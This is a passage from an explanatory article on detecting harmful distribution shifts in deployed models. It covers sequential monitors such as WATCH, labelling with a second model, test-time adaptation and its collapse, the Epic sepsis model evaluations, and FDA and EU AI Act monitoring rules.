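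A second monitor in WATCH looks only at the situations. When it detects a change, the main monitor starts to reweight the reference cases to match the new mix, much as importance weighting does. If the main monitor still raises an alarm, the covariate shift was probably too severe to correct. If it raises an alarm while the second monitor has found nothing, the likely cause is a concept shift. (When both raise alarms, there may also be a concept shift that the method cannot separate out.)

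The table shows the average number of cases between a harmful concept shift and the alarm, with the chance of a false alarm limited to 1%.

| Data | WATCH | Podkopaev and Ramdas |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

WATCH was at least three times as fast as the older test, partly because it used the size of each error, while the older test recorded only whether the outcome fell outside the model's predicted range. But WATCH tests for any change that its reweighting cannot explain, so it can also raise an alarm when predictions improve. Prinster and colleagues had to correct their main theorem, which had left out a necessary assumption. They say the method they tested satisfies that assumption, so their experimental results still hold.

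Both methods need true outcomes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number needed by using another model to label the remaining cases. Suppose a model labels 6% of 1,000 refunds as wrong. In a separate random sample of 100, people label 8 refunds as wrong and the model labels 5. The corrected estimate is 6% + (8% − 5%) = 9%. The correction removes the model's bias on average, so the false-alarm guarantee doesn't depend on the model's accuracy.

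In one test, questions that a language model could not answer began to appear at step 200, and the model's average error passed the limit at step 280. At each step, the monitor received one answer with a true label and 15 without. It raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for a monitor that used only the true labels. With GPT-4.1 as the judge and an automatic setting for how much to rely on it, the alarm came at step 450 on average. The improvement is useful but modest, and the chance of a false alarm in these experiments could be as high as 25%, far more than most operators would want.

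Some monitors use no new outcomes. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) replaces the true errors with estimated ones and reports good control of false alarms on real datasets. Such control depends on how accurate the estimates remain after the shift, which nobody can check without outcomes.

### Responding to an alarm

The right response depends on what caused the alarm, and the designer often doesn't know that yet. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review, credits an early detector called the Drift Detection Method with introducing a warning level below the alarm level. After a warning, the shop could check 50 refunds a day instead of 10, so that it has more evidence by the time it must decide how to respond.

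The agent can abstain from cases it is likely to get wrong if it can recognise them. If the order record names the seller, the agent can leave outside sellers' orders alone and continue with the rest. If it sees only the customer's message, it can't tell which orders those are, so it would have to stop giving refunds altogether.

Handing cases over to a person keeps the service running and gives the agent correct actions to learn from later. Staff time limits how many cases can be handed over. If 500 complaints arrive each day and the staff can handle 50, the shop has to choose the ones where a mistake would do the most harm.

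Restoring an earlier rule is quick and works well when an update caused the harm. It doesn't help when conditions have changed, because every earlier version of the refund agent would also refund outside sellers' orders. Before restoring an old rule, the shop can run it on recent complaints, without acting on its decisions, to see whether it makes the same mistakes.

Retraining is the only one of these responses that can produce a better rule, but it needs cases from the new source, each labelled with the correct action. A designer who follows ADWIN and discards everything before the change would lose the 200 old cases, which are still correct for parcels the shop ships itself. The designer should keep them and record who shipped each parcel. The retrained rule must pass the acceptance gate like any other change.

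### Adapting without outcomes

Test-time adaptation tries to avoid the wait for outcomes by updating a model on new situations alone. Tent, which Dequan Wang and colleagues published in 2021, adjusts a small set of weights in an image classifier to make its predictions more confident. It reduces their entropy,

−Σ p(a) ln p(a), summed over the possible labels a

which is zero when the classifier gives one label a probability of 1. This can help with covariate shifts such as blurred or noisy images, where the classifier's best guess is often right but hesitant.

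A rule can become more confident without becoming more accurate, though. If the refund agent gives "refund" a probability of 90% for an outside seller's order, the entropy is 0.33. Raising the probability to 99% lowers the entropy to 0.06 and makes the agent more confident in the wrong action. A classifier can even reach zero entropy by giving every image the same label.

This collapse happens in practice. In 2023 Shuaicheng Niu and colleagues found that such methods can fail when batches are very small, when images contain a mixture of shifts, or when some labels are much more common than others. In the same year Ori Press and colleagues ran several methods for much longer than usual. Nearly all of them eventually did worse than a model that never adapted, and resetting the model to its original weights at regular intervals worked at least as well as the more elaborate methods.

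Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, accept that adaptation only postpones failure and add an alarm. After each update, the monitor runs the new model on 1,000 old cases with known labels and finds the level of uncertainty that best separates its errors from its correct answers. It then estimates

error on new cases ≥ share of new cases above that level − share of old cases above it that were correct

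If the model is uncertain about 40% of the new cases, and 10% of the old cases were uncertain but correct, the error rate on new cases is at least 30%. This holds only if correct but uncertain answers do not become much more common after the shift. The alarm applies the estimate to the running average and subtracts a margin for chance.

Schirmer and colleagues tested four adaptation methods, including Tent. Under severe image noise, the alarm went off within 25 steps for all four, and it stayed silent on images without any shift. They also deliberately made Tent collapse by using a very high learning rate, and the monitor detected the failure soon afterwards. With two methods that adapt only the last layer, uncertainty was unreliable, and the alarm failed under severe shifts until they replaced uncertainty with a different measure.

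The monitor would not help much with the refund agent. The agent is as confident in its wrong refunds as in its correct ones, so the share of uncertain cases would stay the same, and the lower bound would still hold but be far too low to raise an alarm.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment matters. Epic Systems, which supplies record software to hospitals, developed a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic developed the model using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and hundreds of hospitals later used it.

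In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published an independent test of Epic's sepsis prediction model, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. It covered 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, or 7%. The researchers measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63.

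With the alert set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 (12%) involved sepsis. It missed another 1,709 cases of sepsis, or 67% of all cases. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given antibiotics in time, the patients an alert could have helped most.

Epic replied that the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. It also said that they had used a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to assess many patients. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more cases, and the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. Epic's point about tuning is stronger, and it later released a version that hospitals can train on their own patients.

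Later studies of the original model gave mixed results. Patrick Lyons and colleagues (2023) found AUCs between 0.55 and 0.73 at nine hospitals in one network, so a single hospital's result is a poor guide to the others. Fahad Kamran and colleagues (2024) found an AUC of 0.62 at Michigan when they used only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also left out scores from after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis, the model did about as well as chance, so it seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors were already acting. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned about 600 emergency patients to care with or without the alerts. Patients in the alert group received antibiotics sooner, which suggests that an inaccurate model can still help if it prompts staff to act.

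The Michigan study doesn't show that the model got worse over time, because it had no earlier local measurement to compare with. The gap between its results and Epic's figures may come from different patients, a different definition of sepsis or a different way of counting scores. A hospital that had measured outcomes from the first day could have separated these explanations.

Wong and colleagues counted sepsis alerts at 24 US hospitals around the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, and Michigan's hospital turned the alerts off in April 2020. Staff could see the increase at once because it was a change in the model's actions, but they could not tell from the count alone how many alerts were wrong, since severe Covid can itself cause sepsis.

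### What regulators require

Medical regulators traditionally approve a fixed product, which is awkward for a system that goes on learning. A 2022 amendment to US law lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan together with its device. Guidance that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finalised in December 2024 recommends three parts:

- a description of the planned changes
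- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each change
- an assessment of the benefits and risks

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application. In effect, the FDA approves the acceptance gate in advance. A plan can cover retraining on data from new hospitals, but not a change that nobody foresaw. The law also lets the FDA require the manufacturer to notify it if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

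The European Union's AI Act applies to more than medicine, but its strictest duties cover only "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A shop's refund agent probably would not count as high-risk. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life. If the system goes on learning in use, its developers must also eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Article 72 requires providers to follow a written monitoring plan and to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's use. As in the US, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment do not require a new assessment.

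These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the EU has postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Neither Article 15 nor Article 72 sets a false-alarm rate or a maximum delay for detecting harm. Sequential tests could provide both, but according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), nobody has yet used them to judge whether the evidence behind a system's oversight is sufficient.
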